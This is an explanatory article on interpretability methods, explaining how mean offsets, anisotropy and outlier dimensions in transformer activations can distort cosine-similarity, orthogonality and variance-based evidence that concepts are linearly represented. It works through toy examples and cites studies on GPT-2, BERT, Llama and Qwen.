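# How anisotropy and outlier dimensions distort geometric evidence for linear concepts in transformers

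## What geometric evidence is offered that concepts are linear?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at every layer holds a list of numbers for each token, called its activation. A list of $d$ numbers is also a point in a $d$-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance and angle between two activations, and find the directions in which a large collection of them spreads out. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in this space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 149 new papers using the term in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

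Much of the evidence for the hypothesis that concepts are linear consists of angles and variances. These depend on the concept under study, but also on the overall distribution of activations, which in transformers tends to be centered away from zero and stretched along a few directions (anisotropy).

### Activations, the residual stream and normalization

Researchers usually read activations from the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a running sum: the token's embedding, which is the vector the model looks up for that token at the start, plus the output of every layer so far. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from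 the Inside*,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum once the attention output is in. Because layers only add, a large vector from an early layer stays in every later activation until some layer adds its negative.

Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In theory, no single coordinate should therefore be special, but some are in practice. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training.

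The equation above leaves out one step. Before attention or the MLP uses an activation, the model rescales a copy of it. Many models do this with LayerNorm, which turns a vector $x$ into

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i,$$

with $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the same $d$ coordinates. A learned gain and shift for each coordinate follow. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, restated the formula as geometry: remove the part of $x$ that lies along the all-ones vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, then stretch or shrink what remains to length $\sqrt{d}$. The Llama models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, obtained by dropping the subtraction. It divides each coordinate by the root mean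 square $\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum x_i^2}$ and applies the gain.

The $\mu$ in LayerNorm is a single number, computed separately for each token by averaging the coordinates of its vector. Neither LayerNorm nor RMSNorm subtracts the dataset mean, which is a vector obtained by averaging each coordinate over many tokens. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that activations have, on average, almost no component along the all-ones vector, even in the models with RMSNorm. The mean activation must therefore have almost no component along it either, so any large offset the activations share lies almost entirely in directions that LayerNorm's subtraction does not change.

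However, normalization can change the angle between two activations between the residual stream and the next layer's input. Dividing a vector by a single number doesn't change its direction, but the learned gain multiplies different coordinates by different factors.

### Angles, averages and spread

A toy case with two coordinates is enough to define the measurements. Suppose the first coordinate tracks the length of a text and the second its language, with $+1$ for French and $-1$ for English. Four texts give four activations:

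| Text | Activation | After subtracting the dataset mean |
|---|---|---|
| short, French | (8, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| long, French | (12, 1) | (2, 1) |
| short, English | (8, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| long, English | (12, −1) | (2, −1) |

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For the two French texts it is $8 \times 12 + 1 \times 1 = 97$. The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, here about 8.06 and 12.04. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

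$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \frac{97}{8.06 \times 12.04} \approx 0.999.$$

Two vectors point in the same direction if their cosine is 1, point in opposite directions if it is −1, and are orthogonal, or at right angles, if it is 0. The dot product is one example of an inner product, a rule that defines lengths and angles in a space.

In the toy case all six pairs of texts have a cosine above 0.96, whether or not they share a language. The dataset mean is $(10, 0)$, and it dominates every dot product. Centering, which here means subtracting that mean, changes the picture completely, and not in favor of language: the two French texts now have a cosine of −0.6, while the short French and the short English text have one of +0.6. Length varies more than language does, so length decides the angles. (LayerNorm's subtraction would have done something different again. It takes the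 short French text to $(3.5, -3.5)$, since the average of 8 and 1 is 4.5.)

Covariance describes this spread. The variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance from its mean, which is 4 for length and 1 for language. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their centered values, which is 0 here. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance orthogonal to the earlier ones. In this example, PC1 is the length axis and accounts for 4/5 of the variance, while language, the concept of interest, accounts for the other 1/5.

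Subtracting the English activation from the French one at each length gives $(0, 2)$ both times, because the offset and length cancel. This makes difference vectors attractive as evidence, although the cancellation is perfect here only because the pairs match perfectly.

### What "linear" can mean

The oldest interpretation of linearity treats a concept as a constant difference between vectors. In word vectors from the early 2010s, "queen" minus "king" was close to "woman" minus "man", which suggested that adding a single vector turns the male word into the female one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) makes this idea exact for pairs of outputs that differ in only one concept. It defines the concept as linearly represented if the difference vectors for all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector. Steering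 also treats a concept as a vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change what it writes.

On another reading, a concept is whatever a linear readout can recover. A readout, or linear probe, is a vector $w$ such that $w \cdot h$ approximates the value of the concept for activation $h$. The readout $w$ and the displacement $v$ are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of $d$ numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that when the activations are re-expressed through an invertible matrix $A$, the displacement becomes $Av$, but the readout has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to keep producing the same values.

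The third reading concerns the whole activation. It holds that $h$ is approximately a sum

$$h \approx b + \sum_i x_i\, a_i,$$

with a constant vector $b$, one direction $a_i$ per concept, and strengths $x_i$ of which only a few differ from zero for any given text. There may be far more concepts than dimensions, a situation called superposition. Sparse autoencoders are networks that researchers train to find such a list of directions, called a dictionary, from activations alone.

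Activations can be a weighted sum of concept directions even when linear probes cannot recover the weights. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate these two properties in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. With $m$ concepts of which at most $k$ are active at once, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions suffice if the decoder may be nonlinear, while linear decoding needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly with $k^2$. Their analysis also shows that the directions of different concepts need not be orthogonal, as long as each concept's probe is close to orthogonal to the other concepts' directions. For example, suppose "cat" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "happy" has the direction $(1, 1)$, so their cosine is 0.71. The probe $(1, -1)$ still recovers "cat" without error, and $(0, 1)$ recovers "happy".

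The hypothesis has a strong version, which covers every concept a model uses, and a weak version, which covers only some. Lee and colleagues list published counterexamples to the strong version, including days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. Nearly all the evidence supports only the weak version, which is hard to refute because one can always reply that a nonlinear concept is not one of those it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset.

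### Four observations and what they require

Evidence that concepts are linear includes non-geometric results, such as probes that predict well on new texts or steering that has the intended effect. The geometric evidence is mostly of four kinds.

Instances of one concept often have high cosine similarity, either with each other or with a vector that stands for the concept. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues took 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they had language models write roughly a thousand stories per pole, then subtracted one pole's mean activation from the other's. Vectors from two separate halves of the stories had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 when there were only eight stories per pole. This shows that the vectors are reproducible, but any systematic difference between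 two sets of stories would also be reproducible when averaged over enough stories. To find the concepts in ordinary text, they computed the cosine between each token's raw activation and each concept vector. A high cosine is evidence in such a test only if the zero vector is a sensible origin for measuring angles and unrelated activations score clearly lower. How well the second condition holds varies a lot between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine between final-token activations of different prompts is around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in a Pythia model. Cosines for different concepts can also have different centers and scales, so Scherbakov and colleagues standardized each concept's scores before comparing several concepts.

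Unrelated concepts often have nearly orthogonal directions, but this is by itself weak evidence that the model keeps them apart, because two random directions in $d$ dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, with a cosine typically within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of zero. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) studied mathematical concepts in two models derived from Qwen, for which $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.017 and 0.014. He compared each concept's vector, computed from mean activations, with the direction that most raises the probability of the concept's name. In the smaller model the cosines ranged from −0.06 to +0.11, with a median of +0.02, so most were about the size expected by chance. Near-orthogonality is therefore informative only if the directions in that particular space could easily have been far from orthogonal. Its absence does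 not refute linearity either. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on lists of which words appear in passages of Wikipedia. They found that words that tend to occur together received directions that cluster, because the overlap helps the network reconstruct them.

The most direct test of the displacement reading is whether difference vectors are parallel. Park and colleagues found parallel difference vectors in LLaMA-2 for gender, translation and several grammatical changes, among others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a common measure of this agreement, the average cosine between each difference vector and the mean of them all. A high score is evidence about the concept only if the pairs differ in little else, since anything else that changes consistently within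 the pairs also aligns the differences. Even unrelated differences score above zero, because each vector contributes to the mean it is compared with. If $n$ difference vectors have equal length and are mutually orthogonal, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with their mean, which is 0.32 for ten pairs. Results also depend on which pairs are tested. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, which solved 75% of the analogies on the original tests ("a is to b as c is to what?") but under 30% on a larger and more varied set.

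The sparse-sum reading draws its support from variance explained. If a dictionary turns each activation $h$ into a reconstruction $\hat h$, the score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the dataset mean and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the data. A high score counts as evidence about concepts only if variance is a fair proxy for them. In the toy case it is not: a dictionary that reconstructs length perfectly and ignores language explains 80% of the variance. The reference point matters even more. If one measures the denominator from zero, as $\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2$, a "dictionary" that returns the constant vector $(10, 0)$ for every text scores 95%, and it has represented nothing.

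### Origin, inner product and baseline

All four measurements depend on choices that papers often leave unstated. One such choice is the origin. Moving it changes both the cosines between activations and the variance explained when computed about zero, as the toy case shows, but it does not change difference vectors.

Geometric evidence also depends on the choice of inner product. Park and colleagues observe that a language model's next-word probabilities depend only on the dot products between the final activation and the vector for each word. Transforming the word vectors by any invertible matrix and the activations by its inverse transpose leaves every prediction unchanged, but can change the angles within each space. Training on predictions therefore gives no reason to think that Euclidean angles are the meaningful ones, so Park and colleagues propose a "causal" inner product instead.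 Their argument covers only the last layer. Yao and colleagues note more generally that all three readings of the linear representation hypothesis can be stated without an inner product, but calculating cosines and explained variance requires one.

The null baseline is the set of values a measurement would take if the space held no concept structure. Lee and colleagues consider it hard to specify because it requires an assumption about how activations would be arranged without linear concepts. For example, a test may show that activations do not follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, but rejecting that baseline does not establish that concepts are linear.

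## Why do unrelated activations look alike under cosine similarity?

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors drawn from zero. If all activations lie far from zero in a similar direction, any two of them form a small angle, whatever their texts are about, and the average cosine is high. Researchers call this mean offset anisotropy, but they also use the term for unequal variance, where activations spread much further along a few directions than along the rest. Unequal variance remains after centering, and those few directions can then determine which pairs count as similar.

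### How an offset sets the average cosine

Write each activation as $h = \mu + e$, where $\mu$ is the dataset mean and the deviation $e$ averages to zero. For two independent activations $h$ and $h'$,

$$h \cdot h' = \|\mu\|^2 + \mu \cdot e' + e \cdot \mu + e \cdot e'.$$

The last three terms average to zero, which leaves $\|\mu\|^2$. The average squared length of an activation is $\|\mu\|^2 + V$, where $V$ is the total variance, the sum of the variances of all coordinates. If all activations have roughly the same length, dividing one average by the other gives

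$$\mathbb{E}\,\cos(h,h') \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + V}.$$

So the average cosine depends on the size of the offset relative to the spread, not on the number of dimensions or any concept.

Suppose an activation has 1,000 coordinates. For every token, 999 of them are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last is always 100. Then $\|\mu\|^2 = 10{,}000$ and $V = 999$, so the average cosine is about 0.91, although two activations share only the constant. Dropping that coordinate lowers the average to 0. Centering does the same, because the coordinate never varies.

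Nearly all pairs in this example score between 0.90 and 0.92. Part of this small variation reflects agreement in the other 999 coordinates, but almost as much reflects only how far each activation lies from the mean, since an activation far from the mean scores lower with every other activation. Such small differences above a high baseline can easily come from something irrelevant. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) used cosine similarity to measure how close programming languages are to English in a model's activations. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the result had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with the average length of the code samples.

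The same paper's figures fit the formula, which implies that the mean-norm ratio (the length of the mean activation divided by the typical length of an activation) should be about the square root of the average cosine of random pairs. The lowest average cosine in any layer of the three models was 0.74, whose square root is 0.86, and all the ratios were above 0.85.

The approximation fails when the lengths of activations vary a lot. For independent pairs, the exact average is

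$$\mathbb{E}\,\cos(h,h') = \left\| \,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{h}{\|h\|}\right] \right\|^2,$$

the squared length of the mean that results from first scaling every activation to length 1. Here every token counts equally, whereas in $\mu$ and $V$ a single token with an enormous activation can outweigh thousands of others. Suppose that one token in a thousand has 10,000 in some other coordinate and 0 everywhere else. The approximation then drops to 0.09, but the true average stays at 0.91. Transformers do produce such tokens, often at the start of a text, so it is safer to average the cosines themselves than to use the formula. The exact version also shows that the average over independent pairs cannot be negative.

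### When one coordinate decides every comparison

If the last coordinate is instead +100 or −100 with equal probability, the mean is zero, so the average cosine is 0 and centering changes nothing. But each pair still has a cosine of about +0.91 if the two signs agree and about −0.91 if they differ. The other 999 coordinates barely affect the result, whatever concepts they represent. If the sign depended on whether the token is a punctuation mark, cosine similarity would separate punctuation from words perfectly but reveal almost no other concept.

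Real outlier dimensions usually have values that are both large on average and highly variable. The average cosine does not separate the effects of these two properties, but it was the first measure of anisotropy in language models to become standard.

### The narrow cone

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's activation depends on the sentence around it by comparing different occurrences of the same word in three early language models: the recurrent network ELMo and the transformers BERT and GPT-2. A cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences would suggest that context matters little if random words averaged 0, but that it matters a lot if they averaged 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore estimated the average cosine between random words in each layer, from a sample of 1,000, and subtracted it from the similarity between occurrences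 of the same word.

This baseline was high in every layer of the three models except ELMo's input layer, which ignores context. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbed until the cosine between two random words was almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the activations as occupying a narrow cone and suggested that high anisotropy is inherent to contextualization, or at least a by-product of it.

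After the subtraction, words from the same GPT-2 sentence were no more alike than random words, and activations in the last layer seemed to depend almost entirely on context. But subtracting a baseline corrects only the general level of the cosines and does not change which coordinates make one pair score higher than another. In the example with +100 and −100, the baseline is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing.

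### Which coordinates supply the similarity?

Since a dot product is a sum over coordinates, cosine similarity is one too. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this to work out how much coordinate $i$ contributes to the cosine of two activations $u$ and $v$:

$$CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine similarity between two activations is a sum of contributions from each coordinate. Averaging this sum over random pairs gives Ethayarajh's measure of anisotropy. If anisotropy were spread evenly across the space, each of the 768 coordinates in the tested models would contribute about 1/768 of the total.

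Timkey and van Schijndel sampled 500,000 pairs from 85,000 English Wikipedia tokens and measured the cosine similarity between each pair's activations in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.981, and a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of it. They call such coordinates rogue dimensions. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of word vectors that give a word the same vector in every context, had average cosines of only 0.10 to 0.13, and no coordinate contributed more than about a tenth of the average.

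In XLNet's last layer, the leading coordinate had a mean of 180, while the other coordinates together had a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. If the leading coordinate were constant, the formula above would give an average cosine of about 0.99. The measured value was 0.884, so that coordinate must also vary from token to token.

A coordinate that hardly varies would raise every cosine by a similar amount and leave the order of pairs mostly intact, so Timkey and van Schijndel tested separately whether rogue dimensions account for the differences in cosine between pairs. They removed the leading coordinates, recalculated the cosines, and correlated them with the originals. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variance in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain.

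| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | $r^2$ without the top coordinate | $r^2$ without the top 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
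| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The last column covers a range because the published values for removing three and five coordinates are identical in every transformer layer. One set is probably a copy of the other.

In BERT's layer 11, the top coordinate supplies most of the average cosine similarity and nearly all the differences between pairs. In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate supplies 76% of the average, yet cosines calculated without it still explain 82% of the variance in the original cosines ($r^2 = 0.82$). Its contribution is therefore mostly the same for every pair, and other coordinates determine which pairs look similar. In GPT-2's layer 11, three coordinates contribute almost equally, so removing one changes little. For Word2Vec and GloVe, $r^2$ stayed at 0.93 or above even with five coordinates removed.

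Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the test with Euclidean distance, which, like difference vectors, does not depend on the mean offset. In layers 7 to 10 of GPT-2, distances computed without the three to five highest-variance coordinates explained less than 4% of the variance in the full distances. Switching from cosine to Euclidean distance therefore removes the effect of the offset but not the effect of unequal variance.

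They also repeated Ethayarajh's analysis after removing five coordinates. The average cosine similarity between random tokens then stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model. In the full space of GPT-2 and XLNet, occurrences of the same word had looked no more alike than random tokens, but with the five coordinates removed they were clearly more similar, so the apparent loss of word identity in late layers was largely an effect of a few coordinates.

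These coordinates carry a limited kind of information. Their values depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa for tokens elsewhere.

#### Do the same coordinates matter to the model?

A coordinate's dominance of cosine similarity could be justified if the coordinate also dominated the model's predictions. To test whether any did, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. Their measure was KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over 10,000 predictions.

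In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the rogue dimensions, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, changed the predictions very little. The gap between these coordinates' share of the cosine and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. A large coordinate can have little effect because later weights may multiply it by small numbers. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary coordinates did, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest. The experiment covers only the last four layers, so it doesn't show whether earlier layers need these coordinates.

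#### Agreement with human judgments

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether correcting for rogue dimensions makes cosine similarity more meaningful. They used 4,577 word pairs from four datasets in which people had rated how similar or related the two words in each pair are. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences, then correlated the pairs' cosine similarities with the human ratings.

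Standardization, which centers each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation, worked best. It improved agreement in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Centering alone helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still dominated the cosines because of their high variance. Removing the top seven principal components after centering usually helped but failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Replacing each value with its rank within the activation helped everywhere, though often less than standardization.

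Earlier studies found that late layers match human judgments poorly, and concluded that these layers specialize in predicting words at the expense of meaning. After standardization, late layers matched human judgments as well as middle layers or better, so they did contain information about meaning, but raw cosine similarity had hidden it. The test covers only the meanings of single words, averaged over many contexts, and gives no direct evidence about concepts such as honesty.

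Raw comparisons can still be useful when the average cosine is high. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski, 2025) studied XLSR-53, a speech transformer. In layer 22, one coordinate has a mean of about 27,000, and the next largest mean is about 8,000. The paper reports an anisotropy of 0.46. Its definition subtracts the cosine from 1, but it treats high values as strong anisotropy, so the average cosine could be either 0.46 or 0.54.

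They then used raw cosines to search 1,000 Spanish recordings for spoken words that each occurred in ten of the recordings. Among the five best matches, 69% contained the word, compared with 28% with conventional acoustic features. They chose the best layer for each result afterwards, which favors both figures, but they report that the search also worked in the last layers, where anisotropy was strongest. So the order of the cosines can be informative even when their absolute values are not.

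### What each measure of anisotropy misses

Rudman and colleagues object to the average cosine on more basic grounds. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, define a distribution as isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction. By this definition, the mean is irrelevant. Their own measure, IsoScore, starts from the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ along the $n$ principal components. It rescales this list, measures its distance from a list of equal variances, and converts the distance into a score between 0 and 1. The published formula has several steps but simplifies to

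$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{k-1}{n-1}, \qquad k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $k$, the participation ratio, is an effective number of dimensions. A third common measure is the share of the variance that lies along PC1. The 1,000-coordinate example shows how much the three can disagree:

| The large coordinate | Average cosine | PC1 share | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
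| always +100 | 0.91 | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| +100 or −100 at random | 0 | 91% | 0.0002 |
| removed | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |

In the first row, IsoScore and the PC1 share don't show that all activations point almost the same way, and in the second, the average cosine doesn't show that one coordinate determines every comparison. Rudman and colleagues list six properties that a measure of isotropy should have, such as being unaffected by the mean and rising steadily with the number of dimensions in use. In their tests, the average cosine has only one of the six, invariance to rotation. That is a fair criticism if isotropy is defined by variance alone. But the mean offset is what matters for interpreting a raw cosine, and IsoScore is designed to exclude it.

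The average cosine is a particularly misleading test of whether centering has made activations isotropic, because centering brings it close to zero for any activations of similar length, however uneven their variance. Rudman and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier claim that subtracting the mean makes transformer activations isotropic. That claim relied on another measure with the same weakness. They found that IsoScore stayed below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, with no clear decline toward the later layers.

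They also obtained much lower average cosines than earlier studies and suspected that sampling noise explained the difference, because those studies had used as few as 1,000 pairs. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason, since cosines lie between −1 and 1 and the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is therefore at most about 0.03. Timkey and van Schijndel used 500,000 pairs and still found an average cosine of 0.885 in the last layer of GPT-2.

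The PC1 share describes only the first principal component, and its meaning depends on whether the researcher centered the data first. Ethayarajh used raw activations, which would make the share in the first row of the table 91% instead of 0.1%. IsoScore takes all directions into account but barely responds to the others once one dominates. If PC1 holds 97% of the variance, $k$ is 1.06 whether the remaining 3% lies along a single direction or is spread evenly over a thousand.

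*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both the average cosine and IsoScore for each layer, as measures of different properties. This seems right, since average cosine is sensitive to the offset and IsoScore to unequal variance.

### Measurements on recent models

Both forms of anisotropy are common in recent models, but not always together. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested 21 language models with up to 14 billion parameters on sentences in ten languages. For each model they report the average cosine of random pairs and the number of principal components that hold 98% of the variance:

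| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine similarity, but OPT's variance is spread across thousands of dimensions, while nearly all of Qwen3's lies in two. Centering the activations could be enough for OPT, but two directions would still dominate in Qwen3.

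Directions with high variance need not carry the information of interest. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a text's language from its activations. In the layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and BLOOM-7.1B where the variance had collapsed in this way, classifiers given only the dominant components did no better than chance, while those given only the components with the remaining 2% of the variance were right 96% to 99% of the time. The anisotropy did not seem to harm the models, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were also the best at transferring skills from English to other languages.

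When unrelated activations already have a high cosine similarity, little room remains for meaningful differences. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.979 between unrelated questions in Qwen3-30B-A3B, only 0.021 below a perfect match. The paper therefore subtracts a separate baseline for each model and layer before comparing languages.

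Results for the same model can also conflict, and the choice of tokens explains at least some of these conflicts. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the PC1 share in the middle layer of ten models ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, with Llama-3.1-8B at 97%. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the components needed to explain up to 95% of the variance in 25 models. That number collapsed suddenly in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, but declined only gradually in Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2.

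The two studies may disagree about Llama because only Delisle and Tan included its special start token. When they left out the first position of each text, Llama's PC1 share fell from 97% to 3%, while Qwen's stayed at 99.7%. Li and Subramani took activations only at chosen words within sentences, so they never sampled Llama's start token. The largest values they saw were about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

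*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports less concentrated variance than either study. Averaged over its models, the most variable coordinate held about 9% of the variance and the top five about 19%. These shares may be lower partly because PC1 can combine several coordinates and so hold more variance than any one of them, and partly because this study used a different sample of prompts and tokens.

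Average cosine similarity also depends on how researchers pair tokens. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* found that the average cosine between the final tokens of different prompts hardly changed from layer to layer. It contrasts this with another study, which found that cosines in Llama rise with depth when both tokens come from the same prompt. Tokens in one prompt share a context, so their similarity is not a baseline for unrelated texts.

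### Are transformers bound to be anisotropic?

Researchers first attributed anisotropy to training data. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) summarizes their explanation, which starts from the fact that most words in a model's vocabulary are rare. Because training lowers the probability of words that do not occur, it keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused words in the same direction, and they drift away from zero together. If anisotropy followed from the architecture instead, every geometric study of a transformer would have to assume it.

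Godey and colleagues tested whether rare words alone explain the high cosines. They measured average cosines in models that process characters or bytes, where the problem of rare words should be much smaller, and found high values in at least one layer of each model. Three speech models had averages of at least 0.2 in every layer. Results for vision transformers were mixed. MiT seemed isotropic, and ViT had low values in every layer. Most of the convolution-based vision networks they tested were isotropic, and most of those networks don't use self-attention.

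Godey and colleagues then looked for a cause in the attention mechanism. Attention compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from the others, and gives most weight to the tokens with the largest dot products. In a single untrained transformer block, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. Adding a larger shared offset to the inputs made attention sharper, meaning it concentrated on fewer tokens. Across a BERT model's training checkpoints, queries and keys drifted along a common axis and attention became sharper. They infer that training favors sharp attention, which in turn favors anisotropy.

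This evidence better supports the claim that transformers tend to become anisotropic than the claim that they must. The untrained block shows only a small increase, and an earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), acknowledges that this experiment leaves out training dynamics. The checkpoints show that drift and sharp attention develop together in one model, but they don't establish which causes the other.

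One of their arguments against drift as a full explanation is also weaker than it looks. In several models, they found no significant correlation across layers between the length of the mean activation and the average cosine. But the average cosine depends on the mean's length relative to the spread of the activations, so a layer can have a longer mean and still a lower average cosine. By the formula above, a high average cosine always means that the activations, scaled to length 1, share a direction.

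*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces and that training optimizes their final LayerNorm for isotropy. Other measurements show strong anisotropy earlier in Pythia networks. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports an average cosine of about 0.8 for a Pythia model, excluding the last layer, and Delisle and Tan report a PC1 share of 96% in the middle of Pythia-6.9B. All three results can be true, because a model may be highly anisotropic inside and still produce isotropic outputs. Machina and Mercer's counterexample therefore refutes the claim that transformers must end up with anisotropic outputs, but it is little evidence that the residual stream is isotropic in the middle layers.

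Anisotropy does not require attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that uses a recurrent mechanism instead of attention. These states differ in kind from a transformer's residual stream, so this figure is not strictly comparable with those for transformers.

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) compared versions of a small Llama model that could attend only to earlier tokens with versions that could attend in both directions. The average cosine similarity was higher in every layer with attention in both directions, although the researchers had expected it to be lower.

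More recent explanations again focus on training. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) treat activations as lying near a curved surface and argue that training mainly amplifies directions along that surface. To test this, they estimated these directions from activations at several stages of training. The gradients, which determine how training changes the model, were unusually strong along these directions, and more uneven than along an equal number of perpendicular directions.

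Their theory also predicts that the vectors of frequent words move less during training. This held in Pythia and SmolLM2, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. In two EuroBERT models the correlations were only −0.2 and +0.1, perhaps because their training data was more evenly balanced across languages.

The optimizer may contribute too. Holmström and colleagues cite work that traces anisotropy partly to Adam, which may also make single coordinates special. They propose training with a modified version of Adam as a clean test. The research institute AIRI summarizes a study in which the peak anisotropy of decoder models, such as GPT, kept growing as training continued.

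Holmström and colleagues also compared two versions of BLOOM-560M that had the same architecture and differed only in training. In the layer they examined, the original model needed 20 components to explain 98% of the variance. The version trained further to follow instructions needed only two in the corresponding layer, and its variance had collapsed across a stretch of ten layers.

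## Where do extreme activations come from, and does the model need them?

Transformer activations contain two kinds of extreme values. An outlier dimension is a coordinate with unusually large values at most tokens. A massive activation is an extreme value in a fixed coordinate at only a few tokens, often the first token of the text. Leaving out the first token may remove massive activations from a dataset, but it barely affects outlier dimensions, which are just as large at the remaining tokens.

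### Telling them apart

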